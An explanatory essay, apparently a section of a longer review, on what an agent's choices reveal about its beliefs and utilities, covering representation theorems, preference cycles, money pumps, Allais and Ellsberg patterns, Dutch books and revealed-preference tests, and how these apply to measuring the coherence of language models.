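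Other economists, most famously Jacques Drèze, think the observer needs an agent that can influence which state occurs, a situation they call moral hazard. Suppose each of the two agents will receive a charge in any weather and could pay to make rain less likely. The first has no reason to pay. The second finds the charge four times as valuable on a dry day, so it would pay something. But Savage's theory assumes that the agent cannot influence the states, so his theorem no longer applies. Baccelli denies that such influence is necessary and argues that some rivals to expected utility theory suffer less from the problem. The decision theorist Robert Nau would instead take credences as basic and learn about them from what people say. For AI systems, this brings back the earlier difficulty that a reported probability may have no connection to the system's decisions.

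### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Even if utilities are constant across states, Savage's theorem does not show that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the agent uses a different rule for choosing.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give an example in which the agent's degree of belief b in an event is

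b = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

where p is the probability that the theorem assigns. If p is 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather, the agent believes in rain to degree 3 and in dry weather to degree −0.75. These numbers are plainly not probabilities. Suppose the agent weights each utility by 1 − 1/(b + 2). The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent chooses just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all such representations are real. On this view, an agent can think rain more likely than snow, but it makes no sense to say that it thinks rain much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. People decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a former president being an alien, but they hesitate between two equally absurd claims about politicians. The size of the gap between their degrees of belief would explain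 the difference. This is a good reason to think that such gaps have real sizes, but it relies on how long people take to choose, which a preference relation doesn't record.

### Jeffrey's looser scale

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, an agent has preferences between propositions, including propositions about its own acts. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. The theory doesn't need the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires, but an agent's preferences determine less about its beliefs and desires than they do in Savage's theory. Two agents waiting for news of a parcel give an example.

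| | Lost | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's credence | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First agent's value | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second agent's credence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second agent's value | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The news that the parcel is either late or on time is worth (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 2)/0.5 = 1 to the first agent and (0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1)/0.75, or about 0.67, to the second. Both rank this news below "on time" and above "late". They also rank every other combination the same way. "Lost or on time" is worth 0 to both, and "lost or late" is worth −0.67 to the first and −1 to the second, so both rank it between "late" and "lost". Yet the first agent thinks the parcel is twice as likely to be lost as on time, and the second thinks the reverse, so their preferences do not determine which of the two events an agent considers more probable.

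The second agent's numbers come from the first's by a fractional linear transformation. In general, if p and v fit the preferences, so do

p′ = p × (cv + d) and v′ = (av + b)/(cv + d),

provided that cv + d is always positive, that the new probabilities add up to 1 and that ad is greater than bc, which keeps the order of the values. In the example a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. When c is zero, only the zero and unit of the value scale change, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Any other c changes the probabilities too.

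### Lewis's argument

The philosopher David Lewis argued that even an observer who knew every fact about what an agent does and senses would face a much wider choice of interpretations. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, spells out the argument for an ideal agent, which maximises expected value, revises its beliefs by the laws of probability and never changes its basic values. The observer knows how the agent behaves, what sensory evidence it has received, and how it would have behaved had the evidence been different.

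The argument needs possible worlds that are identical in everything the agent will ever do or sense. They might differ only in what happens to a parcel long after delivery, when the agent can no longer learn anything about it. Elliott gives numbers for three such worlds.

| Interpretation | Credences in worlds 1, 2, 3 | Values of worlds 1, 2, 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 6, 9 | 7 |
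| Twisted | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 | 7 |
| Reversed | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9, 6, 3 | 7 |

On the original interpretation, the probability-weighted average value of the three worlds is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9)/0.6 = 7. The twisted interpretation changes the credences and adjusts the values to compensate, so the three worlds still have a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7. Only that total and that average affect the agent's choices, because no act brings about one of the three worlds rather than another. New evidence doesn't distinguish the interpretations, because it either rules out all three worlds or leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The first two interpretations still describe very different agents, since one agent thinks the third world is the most likely of the three and values it most, while the other is certain that it is not actual and values it least.

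This argument uses Jeffrey's theory, which already allows the same preferences to fit different beliefs and desires when a fractional linear transformation connects them. No such transformation connects the original and twisted interpretations, so this ambiguity goes beyond the one built into the theory. Elliott also points to similar results for other decision theories, including theories like Savage's.

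An observer with access to the agent's internals might do better. Suppose the observer could find the physical states that carry the beliefs and those that carry the values, and see how each would work when paired with different beliefs or values. The original credences combined with the twisted values give an average of 6, while the twisted credences with the original values give 4.5, so the observer could tell these two interpretations apart. But this test does not distinguish the original from the reversed interpretation, which assigns the same numbers to the worlds in the opposite order. Elliott expects substantial underdetermination to remain, though perhaps less than Lewis's argument suggests. Researchers can often inspect the internals of AI systems, so this approach would improve on using behaviour alone.

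Lewis's own solution was that the observer should attribute only attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. If a courier's behaviour fits both an ordinary interest in parcels and a combination of bizarre beliefs and bizarre values that cancel each other out, the observer should choose the ordinary interest. Elliott notes that Lewis said little about what makes attitudes reasonable. Observers can draw on what they know of human life when interpreting people, but it is much less clear which attitudes are reasonable for a system whose history consists of training on text.

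### Options that no agent faces

Elliott argues that Lewis's conclusion only appears to contradict Ramsey's and Savage's theorems, because the theorems start from a complete record of preferences, and choices do not supply one.

A person deciding between Thai and Italian food has many other options, such as dancing or singing. Suppose there are 100 options in all. An observer who sees the person take the best one learns nothing about whether they prefer the 83rd to the 84th. To find out, the observer must know what the person would choose if only those two were available. Economists routinely assume that such a choice would reveal the person's actual preference.

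Elliott objects that the person would first have to learn that the other 98 options had gone, because otherwise nothing would explain why they no longer took the best one. Learning this is very different from learning that they will take one of the two. They would have to rethink how the world works, and their preference in that strange situation may differ from their current one. A wider range of options doesn't help either. An agent that could make any proposition true would bring about the best world, and we would learn nothing from its choice about how it ranks the other worlds.

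The objection is strongest against attempts to derive beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. Elliott accepts that small restrictions on the options may leave beliefs nearly unchanged, and many experiments need only small restrictions. A forced choice does not strictly remove a language model's other options, since the model can still refuse or write something else. But it does indicate that someone wants a one-letter answer, which may change the model's beliefs about its situation.

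### Whether the numbers describe a mind

Even an observer who knew all of an agent's preferences would need a reason to think that the theorem's probabilities and utilities were the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the acts that keep her safe, so the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

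Someone who thinks this case is impossible must explain why preferences are so closely connected to beliefs and desires. If the connection is meant as an empirical claim about people, Meacham and Weisberg reply that the evidence is against it. People violate independence and transitivity, and psychologists have rival theories that predict their choices better than expected utility does. Saying that people approximately fit the theorem gives up the precision that made it attractive. Saying only that the theorem's probabilities and utilities would be accurate if people's preferences were coherent is a guess, because nobody has observed people with such preferences.

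The other possibility is to define "belief" and "desire" as whatever the theorem assigns. The assignments are then correct by definition, but an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no beliefs or desires, so a single preference cycle would show that a language model believes nothing. Elliott has proved a theorem that covers frequently irrational agents, but the definition would still need to be connected to what people ordinarily mean by "belief".

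The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* defend a more modest use of the theorems. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the best explanation seems to be that it has the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns. The assignment is then a hypothesis that other evidence could overturn. This suits AI research better than the definition does, because researchers can compare the hypothesis with a system's reports, its behaviour on other tasks and its internal states. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* likewise holds that representations of the same preferences are not all psychologically equivalent.

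*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) avoids the definition by starting with an agent's probabilities and utilities and using them to determine what it ought to prefer. It first ranks acts where one is clearly better than another, then extends the ranking using acts between which the agent ought to be indifferent. Suppose one of 100 equally likely balls is drawn. One ticket wins a charge on balls 1 to 60, and a second wins it on balls 41 to 90. Neither ticket does at least as well as the other on every ball. But the agent ought to be indifferent between the second ticket and a third that wins on balls 1 to 50, and the first ticket is better than the third. So the agent ought to prefer the first ticket to the second.

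Rules of this kind can leave some pairs of acts unranked, and Easwaran does not require every pair to be ranked. An agent that breaks the rules still has its beliefs and desires, so it makes sense to criticise its choices. But the theory derives preferences from beliefs and desires, so an observer who knows only the preferences needs some other way to distinguish between the combinations of beliefs and desires that would produce them.

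### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume much of what these arguments put in doubt: that the agent maximises expected utility, and that the observer can measure that utility, as developers might if the system has adopted its training signal as its goal. They then ask what the agent's behaviour in training reveals about its decisions outside training.

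The central assumption is that the agent acts as if guided by an internal causal model, a set of mechanisms that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. The agent is also assumed to be grounded, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. Many different models can meet this condition.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. Patients come in five equally common types, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. Only types 1 and 4 have healthy blood pressure in training. The developers want to use the system on patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table lists which types recover in training and which would recover with the drug according to two possible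 internal models.

| | Training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3, 4 (40%) | 4 (20%) | 2, 3, 4, 5 (80%) |
| Treatment B | 1, 2, 4 (60%) | 1, 3, 4, 5 (80%) | 1, 4 (40%) |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. They differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never healthy in training. With the drug, an AI that uses the first model chooses B, and one that uses the second chooses A.

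The observer can still work out how much the models could differ. In training, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure. All of them recovered with B and half of them with A. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure, so the predicted recovery rate with the drug lies between 40% and 100% for B and between 20% and 80% for A. The AI could therefore believe that B's advantage over A is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

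Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for when the observer can rule out a decision. If treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and the AI has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out A exactly when

P(healthy) × (recovery rate with B − recovery rate with A) > 1 − P(healthy),

where both rates are for patients with healthy blood pressure in training. Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If 90% of training patients had healthy blood pressure and the rates stayed the same, the left side would be 0.45 and the right side 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Whenever the condition fails in both directions, some pair of models fits all the observations but leads to different decisions.

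Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments can narrow the range. But if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much training data there is. Behaviour also cannot show whether the agent thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have fared equally well. On a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1, the possible difference in expected utility always covers an interval of width 1 that includes zero.

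The bounds also widen if the AI has learned a slightly different goal from the one the developers measure. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers by the developers' measure, there is at least a 0.9 probability that the patient also recovers by the AI's measure. The lowest possible advantage of B over A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and that of A over B from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, so the training data rule out nothing.

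## Kinds of incoherence and what each one breaks

An observer may be unable to choose between several sets of beliefs and utilities even when an agent satisfies every axiom. If the agent breaks an axiom, some of the probabilities or utilities the observer is trying to infer do not exist, and which ones are missing depends on the axiom.

### Cycles

No utility function fits a preference cycle, yet an agent can produce one by following a sensible rule. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have scores of 120, 122 and 124, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers the first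 to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

Tversky designed five gambles to bring out this pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance and take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but to take the better chance when choosing between a and e. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session, and the eight who tended to choose this way went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between each pair of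 gambles. At the end of each session they played one of the gambles they had chosen, and were paid only what they won.

People do not always choose the same way, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another described the rule he was following quite accurately. When asked whether it might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

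In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants, and Tversky tailored new applicants to the 15 students who seemed to follow such a rule. About 31% of these students' triples of choices were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would expect from transitive preferences with random variation. One student, shown his cycles, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then called the rule a reasonable way to choose.

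Tversky selected both the people and the options to produce cycles, so his results do not show how common cycles are. The results also depend on how far apart the options are. Of 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

An agent can have cyclic preferences even if it ignores nothing. Suppose it scores three couriers on speed, reliability and cheapness. The first courier gets 1, 2 and 3, the second 2, 3 and 1, and the third 3, 1 and 2. To compare two couriers, the agent squares the difference on each attribute, which gives large advantages extra weight, and adds up the results for each side. The first courier beats the second by 4 on cheapness and loses by 1 on each of the other two attributes, so the agent prefers the first. By the same calculation, it prefers the second to the third and the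 third to the first. Tversky proved that when an agent compares options by adding up their advantages on three or more attributes, its preferences are sure to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cycles are irrational is that a trader can exploit them through a series of trades called a money pump. Suppose the student with the 75% and 85% preferences holds gamble e. He pays a cent to swap it for d, then a cent each for c, b and a. He also prefers e to a, so he pays a fifth cent to get back the gamble he started with.

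The argument assumes that the student will pay something for any option he prefers, that his preferences don't change, and that he considers each trade in isolation. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* contrasts a naive agent with a sophisticated one, which predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.

Suppose a sophisticated agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds A. It knows that a trader will offer it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging one cent per trade, and will leave at the first refusal. If the agent held B, it would pay to get A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, and it prefers C to A, so it will refuse the second trade. Knowing this, it accepts the first trade and pays one cent in total for C, which it prefers to A.

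Philosophers have revised the money-pump argument to deal with such objections, but the revised versions need assumptions of their own. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's purely mathematical theorem, make substantive assumptions about agents, and warns that these may well be false. An agent may also keep its cyclic preferences even if they cause losses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that such losses push agents towards coherence, but adds that the push may often be too weak to matter. A language model that never meets a trader who exploits its cycles loses nothing from them, but an observer still can't give it a utility function.

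### Incompleteness

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, *Decision Theory* questions whether every agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

An agent that can't rank two outcomes, such as higher literacy and longer lives, may look indifferent between them. An observer can test for this by slightly improving one option, perhaps by giving each new reader a free book. An indifferent agent that values the books must now prefer the literacy option, because it considered the two original options equally good. If the agent values the books but still has no preference, it was not indifferent before.

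A set of utility functions can describe such an agent, though a single function cannot. Suppose one function assigns 3 to literacy, 3.1 to literacy with books and 2 to the longer lives, and another assigns 2, 2.1 and 3. Literacy with books scores higher than literacy alone on both functions, so the agent prefers it. The longer lives score lowest on the first function and highest on the second, so the agent has no preference between them and either literacy option.

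A forced choice hides this gap, but the observer can repeat the question and see whether an even split between the answers shifts after the improvement. The improvement must be large enough that the model reliably picks the improved option over the original. Otherwise the split may stay even because an indifferent model overlooked the improvement.

### Allais's pattern

Independence and the sure-thing principle both require an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common. The encyclopedia entry illustrates Maurice Allais's counterexample with a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

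| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 but lottery 3 to lottery 4. The independence axiom rules this pattern out, because the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each pair give the same prize.

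Let $0 have utility 0 and $2,500 utility 1. If the agent maximises expected utility, its preference for lottery 2 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is more than 0.33, so u($2,400) is above 33/34, or about 0.97. Its preference for lottery 3 means that u($2,400) is below 33/34. The agent still prefers $2,500 to $2,400 and $2,400 to nothing, so the observer can rank the sure outcomes, but can't space them on a utility scale so that expected utility predicts both choices.

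One explanation is regret. Winning nothing may feel worse to someone who turned down a certain $2,400 than to someone who would probably have won nothing anyway. Economists and philosophers have also developed choice rules that permit Allais's pattern, and others that permit the next pattern.

### Ellsberg's pattern and incoherent credences

In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If their credences are probabilities, the first preference means that

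P(red) > P(black),

and the second that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives an inequality that contradicts the first. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, since adding yellow to both bets changes them in the same way. The ranking of prizes is still coherent, because everyone prefers winning to losing, but the observer can't infer a single probability for each colour. A set of probabilities may still describe the person's beliefs, with red fixed at 1/3 and black anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

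Ellsberg's pattern appears in choices, but an agent may also report credences that break the laws of probability directly. Suppose it reports 0.3 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, and treats these as fair prices for bets that pay $1. If it sells one bet on each, it collects 90 cents and must pay out a dollar whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its credences are incoherent, and Andrews uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a model's stated beliefs are.

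Like the money pump, the Dutch book works only on an agent that considers each deal separately. But the expected-utility formula gives wrong answers even if nobody trades with the agent. With these credences, a battery charge that arrives in any weather has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 times the utility of a charge, although the agent gets the charge either way. The result also depends on how the observer divides up the states, because treating "rain or dry" as one state with credence 1 gives the right answer.

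### Menus, wording and repetition

An agent's choices depend on the menu if adding an option changes which of the others it picks. Suppose a delivery agent picks the standard courier over the express one, but picks express when a very expensive private jet is also available. Its pairwise choices may still be transitive, so that an observer can fit a utility function to them, but that function will not predict what the agent picks from all three options.

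For agents that choose with some randomness, the usual condition is that adding an option must not change the ratio between the probabilities of the existing ones. Buchanan and Foster include such a condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, among their axioms for language models. Breaking it is weaker evidence of incoherence than the courier's switch. If an agent picks a van half the time and a red drone half the time, and the observer adds a blue drone that is otherwise identical to the red one, the agent may reasonably pick the van half the time and each drone a quarter of the time. This doubles the ratio of van to red drone without any change in the agent's values.

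An agent may choose differently between the same options when they are described differently. For example, it might accept a courier that "delivers 95% of parcels" and reject one that "loses 5%". The observer can then assign utilities to descriptions, but not to the outcomes they describe. Option labels can have a similar effect. Buchanan and Foster note that a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards the first, should choose each label with 50% probability. An observer can ensure indifference by putting the same option under both labels.

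Choices that vary from one trial to the next may do less harm. An agent that picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 90% has a consistent majority ranking, although no ranking predicts every choice. But random variation can also produce a cycle in majority choices. Suppose an agent adopts one of three rankings on each trial, with equal probability: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Its preferences are never cyclic, yet it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. Tversky argued that random inconsistency alone could not explain such a cycle, which is right if the agent has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes. Partly because other kinds of randomness can explain one, his evidence remains in dispute. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences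 is still lacking.

### Whether one inconsistency spreads

Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading an apple for $1 in some situations and for $2 in others. If an apple is worth both $1 and $2, then by transitivity $1 is worth as much as $2. A loaf priced at $2 is worth both one apple and two. Since prices connect everything the agent can buy or sell, it seems to follow that the agent values all of it equally and that the observer's measurements are all meaningless.

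But this argument uses transitivity, which is the axiom the agent breaks. The agent will still choose $2 over $1. Similarly, a person with two contradictory beliefs doesn't believe everything, even though anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, agrees that an agent with cyclic preferences may have no utilities that hold across all its choices, but suspects that it can still have local or context-dependent utilities.

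How much damage an inconsistency does depends on where it lies. If an agent has cyclic preferences among three brands of packing tape but prefers all three to string, the observer can give the tapes a single place in the ranking and keep everything else. An inconsistency in the outcomes used to set the utility scale is much worse. The observer of the delivery service measured every outcome against a punctual parcel and a lost one, so if the agent's attitude to lost parcels changed with the wording, every utility on the scale would change too.

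*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the answers of six language models departed from the utility function that fitted them best. The models numerically estimated a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. The departures were large and persistent, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise the judgements faithfully. Because the models were judging what someone else wants, the results give little evidence about the models' own preferences. A poor overall fit also doesn't show whether the inconsistency affects every item or comes mainly from a few.

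### Describing outcomes more finely

Some philosophers deny that apparent cycles are real. *Decision Theory* considers someone who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why such preferences must be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity holds whether or not the comparison changes what the person is getting. If it does, the description of the option should include the change, and if it doesn't, the option's value should stay the same.

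If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an observer can remove the cycle by treating "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different outcomes, and likewise for B and C. The agent's three choices then involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice, so the observer can assign a utility of 1 to each outcome the agent chose and 0 to each it rejected. The same method works for Allais's pattern. If winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, lotteries 1 and 3 no longer match in the first two columns, so independence no longer connects the two choices.

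But this always works. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 90 outcomes of this kind, so some utility function fits any record of choices perfectly. The function only restates the record, so an observer who knows 44 of the choices can't use it to predict the last one. AI Impacts makes a similar point about whole histories of behaviour, each of which maximises a utility function that rates it above every other history. Finding a utility function that fits is therefore not evidence that the agent is coherent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* adds that coherence also depends on an agent's internal preferences, so being able to interpret its behaviour as coherent doesn't show that it is.

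A finer description of outcomes is informative only if the observer restricts the distinctions it can draw. *Decision Theory* mentions two kinds of restriction. Broome and others would limit outcomes to differences that an agent could reasonably care about. The observer can also weigh how well a description fits all of the agent's attitudes against how simple it is. In either case, the observer must set the restriction before seeing the choices it is meant to explain. Suppose the observer decides beforehand that regret over passing up a guaranteed prize is the only extra feature that counts. An agent that shows Allais's pattern may still be coherent, but the observer can now test the description, because the agent must satisfy independence whenever none of its options has a guaranteed outcome.

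## Testing a finite set of choices and measuring its inconsistency

Nobody can fully check whether an AI system satisfies Savage's axioms, because they cover preferences between all conceivable acts and any record contains a finite number of choices. Three choices are enough to reveal a cycle, but no finite list of choices can contradict an axiom such as continuity, which requires an exact point of indifference. Checking the other axioms one at a time is not enough. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that an agent's ranking of finitely many events can satisfy the basic axioms of comparative probability even though no probabilities fit the ranking.

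The observer needs a condition that the recorded choices satisfy if and only if some credences or utilities explain them. Economists have studied such conditions since the 1930s in revealed preference theory. Andrews recommends three of them for language models, each with a measure of how badly a record fails the condition. If a model's answers meet one of these conditions, no other test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent by the same standard. The observer also describes the outcomes in advance, as amounts of money or goods, and so can't make every record coherent by describing the outcomes more finely later.

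### Stated credences and sure losses

De Finetti's theorem about Dutch books can be used to test the probabilities an agent reports. Suppose a weather station records exactly one kind of weather at noon, and an agent reports credences of 0.4 in rain, 0.4 in snow and 0.9 in "rain or snow". A trader buys two bets from the agent for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it snows. The trader also sells the agent a $1 bet on "rain or snow" for 90 cents. If it rains or snows, the agent pays out $1 and collects $1. In any other weather, no bet pays. The agent has paid 90 cents and received 80, so it loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

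By the theorem, credences that allow no Dutch book can be extended to a probability for every combination of the events, so a search for sure losses covers everything the laws of probability imply for these reports. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked:

L = the maximum, over all stakes b₁, …, bₙ, of the minimum, over all states, of Σ bᵢ × (1 if event i occurs, otherwise 0, minus the credence in event i),

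where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. A negative stake means that the trader sells the bet instead of buying it. In the example the trader makes 0.1 on three bets of one dollar, so L is 1/30. A computer can find L quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints.

L also measures the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Raising the credences in rain and snow by 1/30 each and lowering the third by 1/30 gives about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.867, which add up correctly. They could not be made to add up if every correction were smaller than 1/30. The agent that reported 0.3 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather also lost 10 cents for certain, but on only two bets. Its score is 1/20, because the correction of 0.1 is split between two credences instead of three.

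To test a language model this way, an experimenter can ask about overlapping events, such as rain in Boston without rain in New York. The experimenter needs to know how the events overlap, but not what the weather turned out to be. Because the test doesn't compare answers with the actual weather, a model with very inaccurate credences can pass. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

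### Choices from budgets

The economist Sydney Afriat found a condition for testing whether a finite set of choices is consistent. Suppose an agent buys hours of van and drone time for a delivery service, and prices change daily.

| | Price of a van hour | Price of a drone hour | Hours bought (van, drone) | Cost | Cost of the other day's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |
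| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 8 and had 2 left over, so its choice suggests it prefers Monday's bundle. Its choice on Tuesday suggests the opposite.

A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to a bundle y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. The agent's purchases break this rule, because Monday's bundle cost 8 on the day the agent spent 10 on the other one.

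By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if there is a utility function that increases with the quantity of each good and ranks no affordable bundle above the one the agent bought. Without a restriction such as this on how utility depends on quantity, every record would pass the test, because a function that gives every bundle the same utility fits any record.

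To find the function, the observer looks for a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each day t, where λₜ is roughly the utility of one more unit of money on that day. For any two days s and t, these numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of day s's bundle at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

No values of utility and λ fit the purchases in the table, because Tuesday's utility would have to be lower than Monday's by at least twice Monday's λ, and Monday's lower than Tuesday's by at least twice Tuesday's λ.

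Now suppose the agent had bought 6 van hours and 2 drone hours on Tuesday, again for 10. That bundle would have cost 14 on Monday, so Monday's choice says nothing against it. The inequalities then have solutions, such as utilities of 0 for Monday and 3 for Tuesday with both λs equal to 1. From these the observer can build a utility function for v van hours and d drone hours:

u(v, d) = the smaller of 2v + d − 10 and v + 2d − 7.

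The first expression is at most 0 for every bundle the agent could afford on Monday, and 0 is the utility of the bundle it bought. The second is at most 3 for every bundle it could afford on Tuesday, and 3 is the utility of the bundle it bought that day. But with the same λs, Tuesday's bundle could have been given any utility from 2 to 4. A finite record that passes the test therefore narrows down the utility function less than the complete preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which determine everything except its zero and unit.

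### Two measures of conflict

Afriat's efficiency index, which economists usually call the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much the observer must relax the comparisons to remove the conflict. The observer chooses a number e between 0 and 1 and takes a purchase to show a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the agent spent. If e is 0.9, the limit is 9, and the Monday and Tuesday purchases still conflict because each alternative cost 8. If e is 0.8, each alternative costs exactly the limit, so the agent could be indifferent between the bundles and the conflict disappears. The index is the highest e that removes the conflict, which is 0.8 in this example. Purchases that satisfy the axiom score 1.

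Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate what a trader could earn from the conflict. A trader could buy 2 van hours and 4 drone hours at Monday's prices for 8 and sell them to the agent at Tuesday's prices for 10. The trader could also buy the other bundle at Tuesday's prices for 8 and sell it at Monday's for 10. The profit is 4 on sales of 20, so the money pump index is 0.2. For each bundle in a longer cycle, the observer takes what the agent paid and subtracts what the next bundle would have cost at the same prices. The index is the sum of these differences divided by total spending.

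The trader is imaginary, and the index only expresses the size of a conflict in money. Echenique and his co-authors applied it to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households. Of these, 396 violated the axiom at least once, but the typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of this size, although the statistical test they used tends to miss real irrationality.

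The two indices can disagree sharply. Suppose van and drone hours both cost 1, and the agent spends 10 on van hours alone. The price of a van hour then falls to 0.4, and the agent spends 10 on drone hours alone, although it could now buy its original 10 van hours for 4. These choices violate the axiom, and the money pump index is 6/20, or 0.3. But the efficiency index is 1, because the drone hours cost exactly as much as the van hours on the first occasion. If e is even slightly below 1, the comparison from that occasion no longer counts and the cycle disappears. The efficiency index depends only on the comparison in a cycle that is easiest to remove, so the 6 the agent could have saved on the second occasion doesn't affect it.

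Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and budget for that choice. Asking about each budget in a fresh conversation would help meet the last condition.

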